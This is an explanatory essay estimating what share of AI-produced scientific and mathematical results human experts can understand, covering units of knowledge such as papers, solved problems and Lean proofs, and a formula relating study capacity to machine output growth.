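# Can a growing number of human experts keep up with machine-produced knowledge?

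## What it means for people to understand machine-produced knowledge

AI systems now produce scientific and mathematical results by proposing hypotheses, running analyses, writing papers and proving theorems, sometimes with little human guidance. Whether people can collectively understand these results depends mostly on how fast machine output (the results AI systems produce in a year) and the number of human experts grow. Machine output can multiply within a year, because a company can copy an AI system and run the copies on more computers. Human experts take decades to raise and train, and their number has grown by a few percent a year.

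Suppose, for illustration, that machine output doubles every year for five years while the number of experts grows by 4 percent a year. Output would then be 32 times its starting level, there would be about a fifth more experts, and each expert would face roughly 26 times as many new results as before.

The two rates may also be linked. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) points out that a researcher who trains in their twenties may still be producing knowledge thirty years later, while computing hardware is obsolete in three to five years, so its owners want to use it heavily while it lasts. If a machine does in hours what a doctoral student does in three years, institutions may hire fewer doctoral students. Jeannot raises this as a risk but has no data for it. If it happened, even the estimate of a few percent a year would be too optimistic.

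The quantity to estimate is the understood share, which is the fraction of results produced in a period that at least a specified number of living people understand. A result here is one claim with its support, such as a theorem with its proof or a measurement with its experiment. An expert is someone with enough training in a specialty to follow and criticize new results in it.

How quickly experts can understand a new result depends on their specialty. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston (1994) wrote that within a subfield, one person can explain a significant theorem to another in minutes or to an audience in an hour, and a reader can learn it from a 15- or 20-page paper in a few hours or days. Explaining it to people in another subfield can take much longer. At a workshop at Bowdoin in 1980, he could explain parts of one proof to topologists in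 two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. For other parts of the proof, the topologists needed the lecture. The number of people who could understand a given result this week is therefore much smaller than the number of scientists, or even of mathematicians.

### Verified and understood findings

"Understand" is hard to define. The most useful treatment for counting purposes is *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026), which separates verified findings from understood ones. A list of publications doesn't distinguish the two. A verified finding is a claim whose correctness someone has checked by methods the field accepts: the authors' own validation, an independent replication, or a computer check of a proof. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the expert community can also explain, defend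 and contest.

Medicine has long used verified treatments that nobody fully understood. Doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way. Patients are better off for both treatments. The distinction between verifying and understanding doesn't imply that people should wait for an explanation before using a verified finding.

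Heidari and Mohseni break understanding into three dimensions. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim and its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it. Capability retention is the community's ability to keep using the necessary skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system. They think people will often still be able to comprehend AI results, and that heavy reliance on AI most readily weakens critical assessment and capability retention.

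Comprehension and critical assessment are easier to estimate than capability retention, because an examiner can test them one result at a time. *Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2019) reports a list of abilities from the philosopher Allison Hills that would serve as a test. A person who understands why something is so can follow someone else's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case. A mathematician who can recite a proof but doesn't know what happens when one hypothesis is weakened would fail the last part. For a single proof, capability retention can mean reproducing the argument without the machine and applying its methods to new problems. For a whole field, it means that new people keep acquiring the skills, which is reflected in the number of experts rather than in any one finding.

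From these definitions, Heidari and Mohseni derive the claim that if AI output outgrows the human capacity to absorb it, the share of verified findings that people understand will fall. The rest of the estimate has to put numbers on this claim. It is nearly a matter of arithmetic, but the share starts to fall only when output exceeds study capacity, meaning the number of results a year that all experts together can come to understand. Until then, output can grow faster than study capacity without any loss. Heidari and Mohseni give no growth rates, so we can't tell from their claim whether that point is decades off or already past. They also propose rules for managing the gap, including labeling findings that nobody can yet explain.

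The requirement is for a stated number of people, and not just one, because a single person can retire or die, leaving nobody able to contest what they said. Machine-produced results add another reason. When people do the research, at least one person has usually understood a good part of a result in order to find it, but a machine-produced result can start with nobody understanding it. The mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, makes this complaint about ten open problems whose solutions OpenAI announced in August 2026. The company published a narration of the model's reasoning, but there was no co-author to write to or invite to a seminar.

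### How a group can understand what no member does

Requiring a single person to understand the whole of a result sets the bar too high, and did so long before AI. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of light produces charmed particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then divided into five regional groups to analyze the pictures. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of them. The team found 47 events with charmed particles, of which 37 passed its checks and went into the final figure. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own article was produced. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result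 might call for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

Hardwig reduces the situation to five people. A knows that m. B knows that n. C has no direct evidence for m but knows that A knows it, and that if m, then o. D takes n from B and o from C, and knows that n and o together imply p. E knows only that D knows p. No one has all the evidence for p. Either D and E know p "vicariously", perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community of five is the knower and only "we know that p" is true. Hardwig suspects readers will find the second answer easier to accept because it preserves the old idea that knowing something requires understanding it. De Ridder (2014), in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge*, later defended a similar view, arguing that scientists depend on one another so strongly that only a collective can have the full justification.

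Hardwig insists, however, that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. If we replace A with an AI system whose argument for m no person has followed, C's step from m to o and D's step to p still stand, but m is missing, and nobody in the community can be asked about it. The chain may still end properly for the purposes of knowledge, since one could say that the AI system has the evidence. But Heidari and Mohseni answer that even if AI systems counted as members of the scientific community, what they understood would still not be human understanding. The understood share counts living people, so by definition it excludes what only an AI system understands.

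Boyd argues that a group grasps something only when its members rely on one another to grasp it and recognize that they could not do so alone, so it is not enough that some person holds each piece. He imagines two car repair shops with equally good specialists. The mechanics in one know what their colleagues do and rely on them, while those in the other work in isolation and distrust each other. A car arrives with a noise that comes from the brakes and the wheel alignment together. The first shop can work out the cause and explain it to the owner. The second may well stop the noise but could not say why it occurred, even though some of its mechanics understand brakes and others understand alignment.

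A workable rule is to count a result as understood when enough people understand each piece of it and those people can put the pieces together when asked. Requiring one person to understand the whole result is too strict. In fields like particle physics, the share of results that counted as understood would be tiny with or without AI, so it would hardly change if people fell behind machines. Assuming that "the community" understands everything in its archive is too lenient, because the share would always be 100 percent, even if nobody could name a person able to explain a particular step.

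### The objection that science has always run on trust

Some philosophers think people make too much of whether a result comes from an AI system, because scientists have always accepted results they could not check.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists manage their dependence on one another through trust between people who can answer for what they do. On the view she describes, an opaque instrument is acceptable as long as someone understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. With many AI applications, there is no such person. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, as a counterexample, arguing that scientists can properly rely on it because they have established that it is reliable. *Living with Uncertainty*, another reply to Koskinen, adds that some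 uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even when people do all the work.

Heidari and Mohseni respond that when a scientist depends on a human expert, the expert still understands the work, and others can question the expert and hold them to account. When nobody understands an AI system's output, the community's understanding has a gap. They say that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that understanding is a separate aim.

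This reply succeeds, at least for the purpose of an estimate, because Ortmann's argument is about when scientists may rely on a system. If he is entirely right, the outputs of a reliable opaque system can count as verified findings, but the number of people who can explain them doesn't change. An opaque system can also produce results that people understand. For example, a mathematician can understand a proof without knowing how a neural network came up with it.

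A related but stronger objection is that scientists already rely on work they don't understand, even without AI. Most physicists could not work out for themselves the theory behind their own instruments. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when individuals stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and teachers, whereas AI can take over a task and leave no human who understands it. Thurston's career includes an exception that involved no machine. In his early work on foliations, a branch of geometry, he proved theorems faster than he could write them up, and outsiders found his papers forbidding. Within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field, and by 1994 he thought few people understood it nearly as well as its practitioners had at its height. He did not believe the subject was exhausted. Collas takes the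 episode to show that the rate of production is a more basic problem than the use of machines. One man's recollection of one subfield cannot establish a general law, but it does show that experts can fall behind new results because the results drive them away.

### Theorems and understanding in mathematics

Thurston wrote of mathematicians, "What we are producing is human understanding", and denied that counting proved theorems could measure progress. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-color theorem, which used a massive computer calculation, was controversial. Thurston thought this was because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that doubts about correctness had little to do with it.

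Thurston was responding to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote his essay often forget this. Fifteen other mathematicians also published responses to Jaffe and Quinn. *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (Jaffe and Quinn, 1994) objected that understanding comes on many levels and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalizing from himself. Heidari and Mohseni therefore cite only one side of a dispute when they use the essay to show what mathematicians "have long held". The understood share depends only on the weaker claim that the number of theorems and the amount people understand can change independently, not on Thurston's view of the purpose of mathematics. The foliations episode is decent evidence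 for that weaker claim.

Formal proof has made it much easier since 1994 for one to change without the other. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, which is precise enough for a program to check every step. The part of Lean that checks proofs is called the kernel. If the kernel is sound and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions. No person has to read the argument. Thurston considered formal proofs out of reach "for the present", though he expected useful software before long. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs.

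The kernel does not check whether a formal statement says what its author meant. Collas relates a case in which mathematicians discovered partway through a project that a statement the kernel had accepted was not the theorem they intended. Lean lets functions return arbitrary "junk" values outside their proper domain (dividing by zero gives zero, for instance), and these values had changed what the statement meant, though every proof remained valid. Collas would therefore ask of any announced formal result who wrote the statement and whether they finalized it before the model started. The kernel's acceptance also doesn't explain why the theorem holds, which hypotheses matter, or where else the method might work. Human referees have traditionally caught errors and helped a field digest new results, and Collas observes that the kernel scales up only the error-catching.

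Counting a result as understood because it passed a Lean check is probably the easiest mistake to make in this subject, since the check is real and anyone can run it. The sign of this mistake is that the share of results counted as understood stays near 100 percent however fast output grows.

### The order of the steps

To estimate the share of machine-produced knowledge that experts understand, researchers can first choose a unit, such as a paper, a theorem or something larger, since the growth rate of output depends on what they count. They can then write the share as a formula in that unit before looking for figures to put into it. They can check the result against cases where people already have some idea how much the experts understood, such as very long proofs. If the formula fits those cases, they can use it to compare ways of dividing the work among specialists and see whether any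 would keep the share from shrinking.

Growth rates for AI and for human experts don't show whether the experts can keep up, because they measure different things. The AI rates measure computing power or pages, the rates for people measure doctorates, and nobody can say how many hours a specialist needs to understand a given amount of machine output.

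## Choosing what to count as knowledge

The understood share is a fraction, so its numerator and denominator must be in the same unit. If experts can study 1,500 papers a year and AI systems write 3,000, experts can understand at most half of them. If the AI output is instead reported as a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and produce), nobody can calculate the share without knowing how many tokens correspond to a paper.

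A usable unit of knowledge should meet three conditions. An analyst must be able to use it to count both human and machine work. The count must not rise when someone repeats a known result, splits it into smaller pieces or writes it up at greater length. And the hours one expert needs to understand one unit, called study time, must stay roughly stable from year to year so that the analyst can convert experts' hours into units.

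### Papers and distinct concepts

Papers are the usual unit for counting knowledge. Databases list them going back more than a century, and funders already use them to judge productivity. They also suit the way people study, and Thurston estimated a specialist's reading time for a single paper. But authors decide how much goes into a paper, and an AI system that drafts one in minutes makes it easy to spread a single finding over ten papers.

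Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, tried to measure the range of ideas in a field separately from the number of papers. She cut article titles into phrases at punctuation marks and at general words such as "study" or "method", keeping no more than the last three words of each phrase. She then counted the different phrases in a sample of 10,000 phrases, which takes about 3,000 articles to collect. Her data covered roughly 440,000 articles in physics, 160,000 in astronomy and 19.6 million in biomedicine. The measure was sensitive enough to expose a database error. A spike in astronomy for 1963 came from 46 medical articles in the *Lancet* that the database had filed under the *Astrophysical Journal*.

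Over 60 to 130 years, the number of papers published annually rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while the number of distinct phrases per sample rose only by a factor of a few. The two also changed at different times. During the Second World War, the number of papers American physicists published fell to a fifth of its earlier level, but the variety of their topics did not shrink. Physics broadened fastest in the 1970s, when the number of papers was flat.

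The method explains part of the difference between thousandfold growth and growth by a factor of a few. Milojević counted the different phrases in samples of 10,000, so the count could not exceed 10,000 and had little room to grow. She fixed the sample size because a larger body of text nearly always contains more different phrases. Her figure measures how varied a field is, not how many ideas it gains in a year, but it is still good evidence that the number of papers is a poor guide to variety. In physics, a sample of papers by teams of more than 100 authors had only 35 percent of the variety of an equal sample by single authors.

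### Solved problems

A count of solved problems does not depend on how authors package their work, and it is usually clear whether someone has solved a problem. The Equational Theories Project, an online collaboration that the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024, shows how such a count can go wrong. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the outcome.

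The project studied magmas, which are sets with an operation that takes any two elements and returns an element of the set, as addition does for whole numbers. A law is an equation that holds for every choice of elements, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, the participants asked whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions, and they had answered all of them by April 2025.

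Most answers did not need a proof of their own. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The participants proved a smaller set of statements in Lean, and programs derived the rest. Many laws also turned out to be equivalent, meaning that each implies the other. The same body of work therefore comes to very different totals:

| Unit | Count | One unit is |
|---|---|---|
| Solved problems | 22,028,942 | an answer for one pair of laws |
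| Statements proved in Lean | 597,582 | one of 10,657 implications or 586,925 refutations that yield the rest |
| Distinct laws | 1,415 | a group of equivalent laws |
| Papers | 1 | the project's report |

A person who spent one minute on each solved problem would need about 184 years of full-time work, while a specialist could read the paper in days. The choice between counting solved problems and counting papers affects the share that experts understand more than any plausible disagreement about the number of experts would.

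The count of 22 million is so high mainly because of repetition. The law x = y holds only in a set with at most one element, and in such a set every equation holds. The project found 1,496 laws equivalent to x = y, and each of them implies all 4,694 laws. This gives about 7.0 million of the 8.2 million true implications, or 86 percent. Once a reader knows which laws are in the group, one sentence explains all of these implications. Showing that a law belongs to the group can be hard, though. For one law, every known proof had come from a computer until the project made one readable. Most of the false implications are also repetitive, since 524 small magmas serve as counterexamples to 13.6 million of the 13.9 million.

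Perhaps two dozen refutations needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean, but it counts once, the same as each of the seven million easy implications. The total also depends on where the participants chose to stop. There are 57,882 laws with exactly five uses of the operation, and including them would have raised the number of pairs to about 3.9 billion.

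Solved problems are a better unit for counting knowledge when people posed them beforehand because they wanted the answers. But counting only those problems leaves out any machine result that answers a question nobody had asked.

### Bits, tokens and lines of proof

Measures of length are easy to collect. Bits measure storage, and tokens measure how much text a model handles, which is why AI companies charge by the token. Bolan and colleagues stored their results in several formats. A list giving a yes or no for every pair of laws took 1.5 gigabytes. A table of ones and zeros, with a key to the laws, took 40 kilobytes after compression. Both files hold the same answers, but the list is 37,500 times as long.

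One could try to solve this by measuring knowledge by the length of its shortest description. Tao and Damek Davis set up a competition along these lines, which Tao announced in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026) on his blog, What's new. Contestants had to condense the 22 million results into a cheat sheet of at most 10 kilobytes that would help cheap AI models answer questions about them. The models did about as well as a coin toss without help, and got about 55 to 60 percent right with a suitable sheet. In a later stage, contestants had to write programs that also supplied a Lean proof of each answer. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes an entry of 175,375 bytes that solved 199 of 200 problems.

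These experiments show how much of the 22 million a short method can reproduce. Bits still aren't a good unit of knowledge, because the length of a description doesn't predict how long it takes to study. A person who memorized the table of ones and zeros could answer every question without being able to explain any of the answers.

Lines of formal proof look more promising because they can be counted the same way for human and machine authors. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) charts the growth of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, in lines of code, including comments and white space. But the number of lines depends on which definitions are already available. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured entries in Mathlib as written and again after replacing every defined term with its definition, down to the most basic symbols. The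 longest entry expanded to about 10<sup>104</sup> terms. As written, entries are about the same length however many layers of definitions they rely on.

Ordinary numerals work the same way, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out. Writing a thousand takes a thousand tally marks but only four digits. So a line of Lean can express more mathematics as the library grows, and a mathematician who finds a neater proof lowers the line count.

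### Researcher-years and weighted results

Researcher-years measure the effort behind a result. Hardwig used them to describe the particle physics experiment. An analyst can also use them to compare people and machines directly, by asking how many researchers it would take to do an AI system's work. But this measure gives failed work the same weight as successful work.

The figure also depends on what work the analyst assumes people would do. More than fifty people contributed to the Equational Theories Project over about seven months. Fifty people working full time would have put in 29 person-years, but the contributors were volunteers, so the real total was probably lower. Working through the problems without computers would have taken 184 person-years, even at one minute each. The search that found the 524 magmas took 165 hours of processor time. Researcher-years are useful for estimating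 how fast AI research effort grows, but measuring knowledge also requires converting that effort into results.

Another option is to weight each result by how much else depends on it. Aksenov and colleagues propose this for Mathlib, using a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A theorem gains weight when it supports other theorems with high weight. They aim to steer AI systems toward mathematics that people would find interesting. A weighted count would probably reduce the seven million easy implications to almost nothing, which is an advantage over counting problems.

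Weighting results by how much other work depends on them would always make last year's output look small, because nothing depends on a new result yet. Outside formal mathematics, researchers have citations but no full record of which claims depend on which others. AI systems could also raise the weights of thousands of results by building them on one another, even if no person used them. Nor do the weights measure study time, since a lemma that half a field relies on may take ten minutes to learn.

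### Millions of entries from one method

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids. Its public database grew from about 300,000 predictions in 2021 to more than 214 million, according to Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2024) in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. If we counted each entry as a unit of knowledge, we would conclude that machine knowledge of proteins had grown 700-fold within a few years.

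EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* give 241,070,489 structures for version 6, 12 percent more than version 4. The institute, which runs the database with Google DeepMind, added 65.7 million entries and removed 39.3 million to match changes in UniProt, a catalog of protein sequences. Nearly all of the other 175 million or so structures were old predictions with a new version number. The increase is therefore a poor measure of how much more there was for biologists to understand.

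Grouping similar proteins removes much of the repetition. The review *Exploring the protein universe with distant similarity detection methods* reports that the earlier 214 million entries form about 54 million groups by sequence. Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe*, grouped them by shape and found 2.30 million clusters with more than one member. The entries can also be divided into domains, the separate structural parts of a protein. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, report more than 361 million domain annotations for about 165 million proteins.

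Even 2.30 million is far too high a count of things to understand, because biologists don't study every cluster and don't have to. They need to know how far to trust the method and how to interpret a prediction when they look one up. They have more to learn when a prediction leads to a new claim about biology. For instance, Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues identified human immune-related proteins that appear to have distant relatives in organisms such as bacteria.

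### A main unit and a check

The best main unit is the distinct result, which is a claim or a family of claims together with the argument or experiment that supports it. Two claims count as one result if an expert who understands either needs almost no further study to understand the other. By this rule, the Equational Theories Project produced roughly forty results, including a dozen or so general techniques and perhaps two dozen hard refutations. AlphaFold counts as one method, plus any separate discoveries people make with it.

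Specialists can't apply the rule to every paper, but they could apply it to a random sample. Suppose they read 200 AI-written manuscripts from a field and find 80 distinct results. Then 10,000 such manuscripts would contain at most about 4,000, and probably fewer, since a larger collection has more duplicates. The specialists should read a sample of human papers in the same way and record how long each result took them to understand. Some results will take far longer than others, but this doesn't matter as long as the average is stable. If machine results become harder over time, the recorded times will increase.

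This unit's weakness is that it relies on judgment. Specialists may disagree about where one result ends and another begins, so at least two should count each sample independently.

A count of distinct title phrases makes a good second unit because it requires much less judgment. An analyst can take 10,000 phrases from the titles of machine-written papers and 10,000 from human-written ones in the same field, since Milojević warns against comparing different fields. If the machine sample has far fewer distinct phrases, the specialists have probably counted repeats as new results. The method needs about 3,000 papers on each side to work well and fails below about 300.

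Synonyms are a problem for this check. Milojević counted them as separate phrases, reasoning that their share would not vary much over time or between teams. That share may vary between people and language models, which could have different habits in naming the same idea. Extracting phrases in several ways, as *Combining keyphrase extraction and lexical diversity to characterize ideas in publication titles* (2022) did for a decade of titles, would help show whether the difference persists.

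The most common mistake is to compare the number of tokens AI systems write with the number of human papers or people, because those figures are easy to find. Suppose experts can study 1,500 distinct results a year. In one year, AI systems write a trillion tokens and produce 1,000 results. In the next, they write ten trillion tokens and produce 2,000 results. The largest share that people could understand has fallen from 100 percent to 75 percent. An analyst who assumed that results had grown tenfold along with tokens, to 10,000, would put the share at 15 percent, but the additional tokens may have been failed attempts, discarded drafts or longer chains of reasoning.

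The analyst can detect the mistake by asking how the estimate would change if the models used twice as many tokens to reach the same results. If the understood share would fall by half, the estimate is measuring the length of the text.

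## Writing the understood share as a formula

Study capacity starts with hours. If a field has N experts and each gives h hours a year to new results, together they have N × h hours. They lose a fraction c of this to coordination cost, which is the time spent on finding, explaining and fitting together what other specialists know. That leaves N × h × (1 − c) hours for study. One expert needs q hours to understand one result, and r people must understand it before it counts, so each result takes r × q hours. Dividing the hours available by the hours per result gives study capacity, K:

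K = N × h × (1 − c) / (r × q)

The understood share of a year's new results, S, is study capacity divided by output, F, and it can't exceed 1:

S = min(1, K / F)

Suppose a small field has 100 experts who each give 200 hours a year to new results, about four hours a week, and lose a quarter of that to coordination. Three people must understand each result, and it takes each of them 50 hours. The experts have 15,000 hours for study and need 150 hours per result, so they can understand 100 results a year.

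When specialists divide a result among themselves, q is the time needed to learn all the pieces once, and r = 3 means that three people understand each piece. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a standard for AI companies in which r is effectively 1. Auditors would question the team responsible for the research, without AI assistance, and each key aspect would need at least one team member who understands it.

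*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) gives a very similar formula for the share of outputs that people or machines can check, with an extra term for machine checks. If machines do 20 percent of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the checked share is 20 + 40 = 60 percent. If the volume doubles, the share falls to 40 percent. If machines can do all the checking, it stays at 100 percent. The understood share has no term for machine checks, since they verify a finding without making anyone understand it.

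K is also the most the experts could manage, since it assumes that exactly three people study each result they take up. In practice, ten people may read one famous proof while nobody reads another. The 100 experts have time for 300 readings a year. If each reading were of a result picked at random from 100, only about 58 percent of the results would get three or more readers.

### The growth gap and the halving time

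Suppose output in this field starts at 100 results a year and doubles every year, while the number of experts grows by 4 percent a year and nothing else changes.

| Year | New results | Results experts can study | Understood share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 122 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 148 | 0.14% |

The rate of decline depends on the growth gap, which is the yearly growth rate of output minus that of study capacity, both in logarithms. If output grows at rate f and capacity at rate k, then after t years the ratio of capacity to output is

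K / F = (K₀ / F₀) × e<sup>−(f − k)t</sup>

where K₀ and F₀ are the starting values. The gap, f − k, is ln 2 − ln 1.04 = 0.693 − 0.039 = 0.654 a year. The ratio halves whenever (f − k)t reaches ln 2, so the halving time is ln 2 divided by the gap, or 1.06 years here. Logarithms are necessary because growth compounds. Someone who subtracted the percentages (100 − 4 = 96) and used 0.96 as the gap would get a halving time of under nine months.

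The formula treats F as independent of K, which assumes that producers keep increasing output whether or not anyone can follow it. If companies slowed down when nobody could understand their results, the gap would narrow by itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that they won't. In its model, the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, and economic pressure leads companies to deploy unverified output instead of waiting. Independence therefore seems the safer assumption for an estimate, though it rests on an argument about incentives rather than on measurement.

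The growth gap determines how fast the share falls once it starts to fall, but doesn't by itself determine when that happens. If machines in the example began with one result a year instead of 100, the experts would have spare capacity for ln 100 / 0.654 = 7 years. People often miss this when they hear that output is doubling and conclude that experts are already behind, or when they see that there are far more experts than machine results and conclude that there is no problem. Calculating the year in which the share drops below 100 percent requires both the gap and today's ratio K / F, and each argument leaves one of them out.

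### One-time gains

A one-time improvement that multiplies study capacity by m delays the fall in the understood share by ln m divided by the growth gap. If better explanations cut study time from 50 hours to 5, capacity rises tenfold to 1,000 results a year. The share then stays at 100 percent for ln 10 / 0.654 = 3.5 years, after which it falls as fast as before. Eliminating coordination overhead would delay the fall by about five months. Requiring only one person, instead of three, to understand each result would delay it by 1.7 years.

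*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who work with AI agents. Automatic checks reduce the human effort needed for novel work, but that effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task, because somebody has to specify the right output.

In the example, study time would have to fall by 48 percent every year to hold the share steady. A result that took 50 hours to understand at the start would have to take under two hours after five years and a little over four minutes after ten. It is hard to believe that anyone could learn to explain and contest a new theorem in four minutes.

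The outlook is much better if output levels off. If output doubles for five years and then stays at 3,200 results a year, the gap turns negative, and the share climbs from 3.8 percent in step with the number of experts, which doubles about every 18 years. The share returns to 100 percent after 83 years, when there are 3,200 experts. A tenfold cut in study time shortens the wait to 25 years. That is a saving of nearly 59 years, compared with the three and a half years the same cut gained while output was doubling, because the gap in the denominator is much smaller.

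### The accumulated stock and the backlog

So far the share has covered one year's new results. The other version covers everything produced up to a given date. Let Q be all the results produced so far and U the number that people now understand. The understood share of the stock is U / Q, and the backlog is Q − U. While there is a backlog, U changes each year according to

U next year = (1 − d) × U + K

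where d is the fraction of understood results that drop out each year because people retire, die or forget.

If nothing drops out of the stock, the experts in the example understand 663 of the 6,300 results produced by the end of year five, or 10.5 percent, compared with 3.8 percent of that year's new results. By the end of year ten they understand 0.66 percent of the stock. The share of the stock they understand falls more slowly than the share of new results because the stock includes the early years, when the experts kept up. The share of the stock is even higher in an older field. If the experts already understood 5,000 earlier results, they would still understand half of the stock after five years. Someone who looked only at the stock could easily miss that the experts had stopped keeping up.

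When output levels off, the difference reverses. The experts can again study every new result 83 years later, but by then they have a backlog of roughly 190,000 old ones, or 60 years' output. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), a simulation of academic publishing, also produces a backlog when journals' capacity stays fixed as submissions rise. It notes that much of the backlog would disappear if capacity grew in proportion to submissions, which corresponds to a growth gap of zero in the formula.

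The stock version measures whether people can explain the knowledge they already rely on, but the version for new results is the better measure of whether they are keeping up.

A falling share does not mean, in either version, that people understand less than they used to, though that is probably the most common misreading of such an estimate. In the example, experts understand 48 percent more new results in year ten than in year zero, and the total they understand grows every year, even as the share of new results they understand drops to 0.14 percent. Anyone who claims that human understanding is shrinking needs to show that U is falling, and a falling share is not enough to show that.

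U falls only if people lose understanding faster than they gain it. With 5,000 understood results and a loss of 3 percent a year, experts would have to relearn 150 results a year to keep U constant, but they have time for only 100. Gan describes a slower way U could fall. People may learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, so automation that reduces entry-level work today would reduce the number of senior evaluators only after the time it takes to train a cohort. Gan says this prediction is still untested.

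Capacity could also shrink because experts give less time. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, models peer review in which researchers know the quality of their own work but the editor sees only how ambitious a paper is. As papers become easier to produce, weaker researchers can more easily imitate stronger ones, and the editor spends more of the reviewers' time on weak work. Reviewers volunteer time according to how much science it helps establish, so they offer less. Past a certain point, their total time stops growing and may decline. If the editor can see quality, however, easier production never reduces reviewers' time in the model and may increase it. Achim's argument is theoretical and concerns reviewing, but it is a reason not to treat h as a constant.

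### Results that arrive with an author

Human science has also grown enormously, but the understood share didn't collapse long ago, partly because the people who produced the papers also read them. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, tracked the first fifteen years of publishing for 41,427 researchers who started between 1900 and 1998. The number of papers per researcher rose in recent decades, but the number of co-authors rose faster. After dividing the number of papers by the average number of co-authors, they found no increase over the century.

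If each expert produces p results a year, then human output is p × N, and N cancels out of the share:

K / F = h × (1 − c) / (r × q × p)

Twice as many experts produce twice as many results and can study twice as many, so the growth gap is zero as long as the other factors don't change. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), a simulation of academic research built on language models, population growth by itself left the load at 2.07 reviews per active reviewer after ten years, against 2.25 in the baseline. Growth in the number of scientists was no reason for the understood share to fall, though the share may never have been high, since the average paper may never have had three people who understood it.

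Authors usually understand their own results, so if r is 1, a human result counts as understood even when nobody else reads it. If r is 3 and one author understands the result, it needs two other readers instead of three.

The number of names on a paper doesn't show how many people understand it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, lists specific authors' taking responsibility for the correctness of results as one of the values of mathematics. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, a set of rules from medical journal editors, requires every author to be accountable for all aspects of the work. But an author can meet that requirement by making sure a colleague resolves any question, and many of the physicists on Hardwig's 99-author paper could have done only that.

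Someone can take responsibility for a machine-produced result without understanding it at all. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of ten sets of proofs, while stating that its system generated the arguments and that claiming human authorship would misrepresent this. People helped prepare the manuscripts, and some may have come to understand the proofs, but the company could take responsibility even if none had. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can also direct an AI system's research and approve its output without understanding it.

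For a mixture, let F<sub>H</sub> be the number of human results and F<sub>M</sub> the number of machine results. Let a and b be the number of people who already understand a typical human or machine result when it appears. If both take the same study time per reader and experts choose what to study at random, the share is

S = min(1, N × h × (1 − c) / (q × [(r − a) × F<sub>H</sub> + (r − b) × F<sub>M</sub>]))

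If a reaches r, human results need no further study and the formula gives the share for machine results alone. For a machine result that nobody understands, b is 0.

Suppose the 100 experts face 100 human results, each with one author who understands it, and 100 machine results with no such author. The human results need 10,000 hours of study and the machine results 15,000. The experts have 15,000 of the 25,000 hours needed, so they can understand 60 percent of the mixture.

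Experts probably won't choose results at random, though, and may well start with those whose authors they can ask for help. If machine output doubles every year and human output keeps pace with the number of experts, after five years there will be about 122 human results and 3,200 machine results. Experts who study the human results first will understand all of them and have time left for 41 of the machine results. They will then understand 4.9 percent of all results but 1.3 percent of machine results, so an estimate should give the two shares separately.

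## Counting the experts and how fast their number has grown

Calculating study capacity requires N, the number of experts, and calculating the growth gap requires N's yearly growth rate. Governments regularly survey their researchers, but the surveys cover everyone who does research, and only a small fraction of those people are experts in a particular specialty. An analyst has to start with the number of researchers and estimate how many of them are experts.

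### Whom to count

Most official counts of researchers follow the Frascati Manual, the OECD's rulebook for measuring research and development (R&D). It defines researchers as professionals who create new knowledge, products or methods, or who manage such projects. An engineer who plans R&D projects for a carmaker therefore counts as a researcher, just as a professor of topology does. Our World in Data notes that master's and doctoral students also count if they do R&D.

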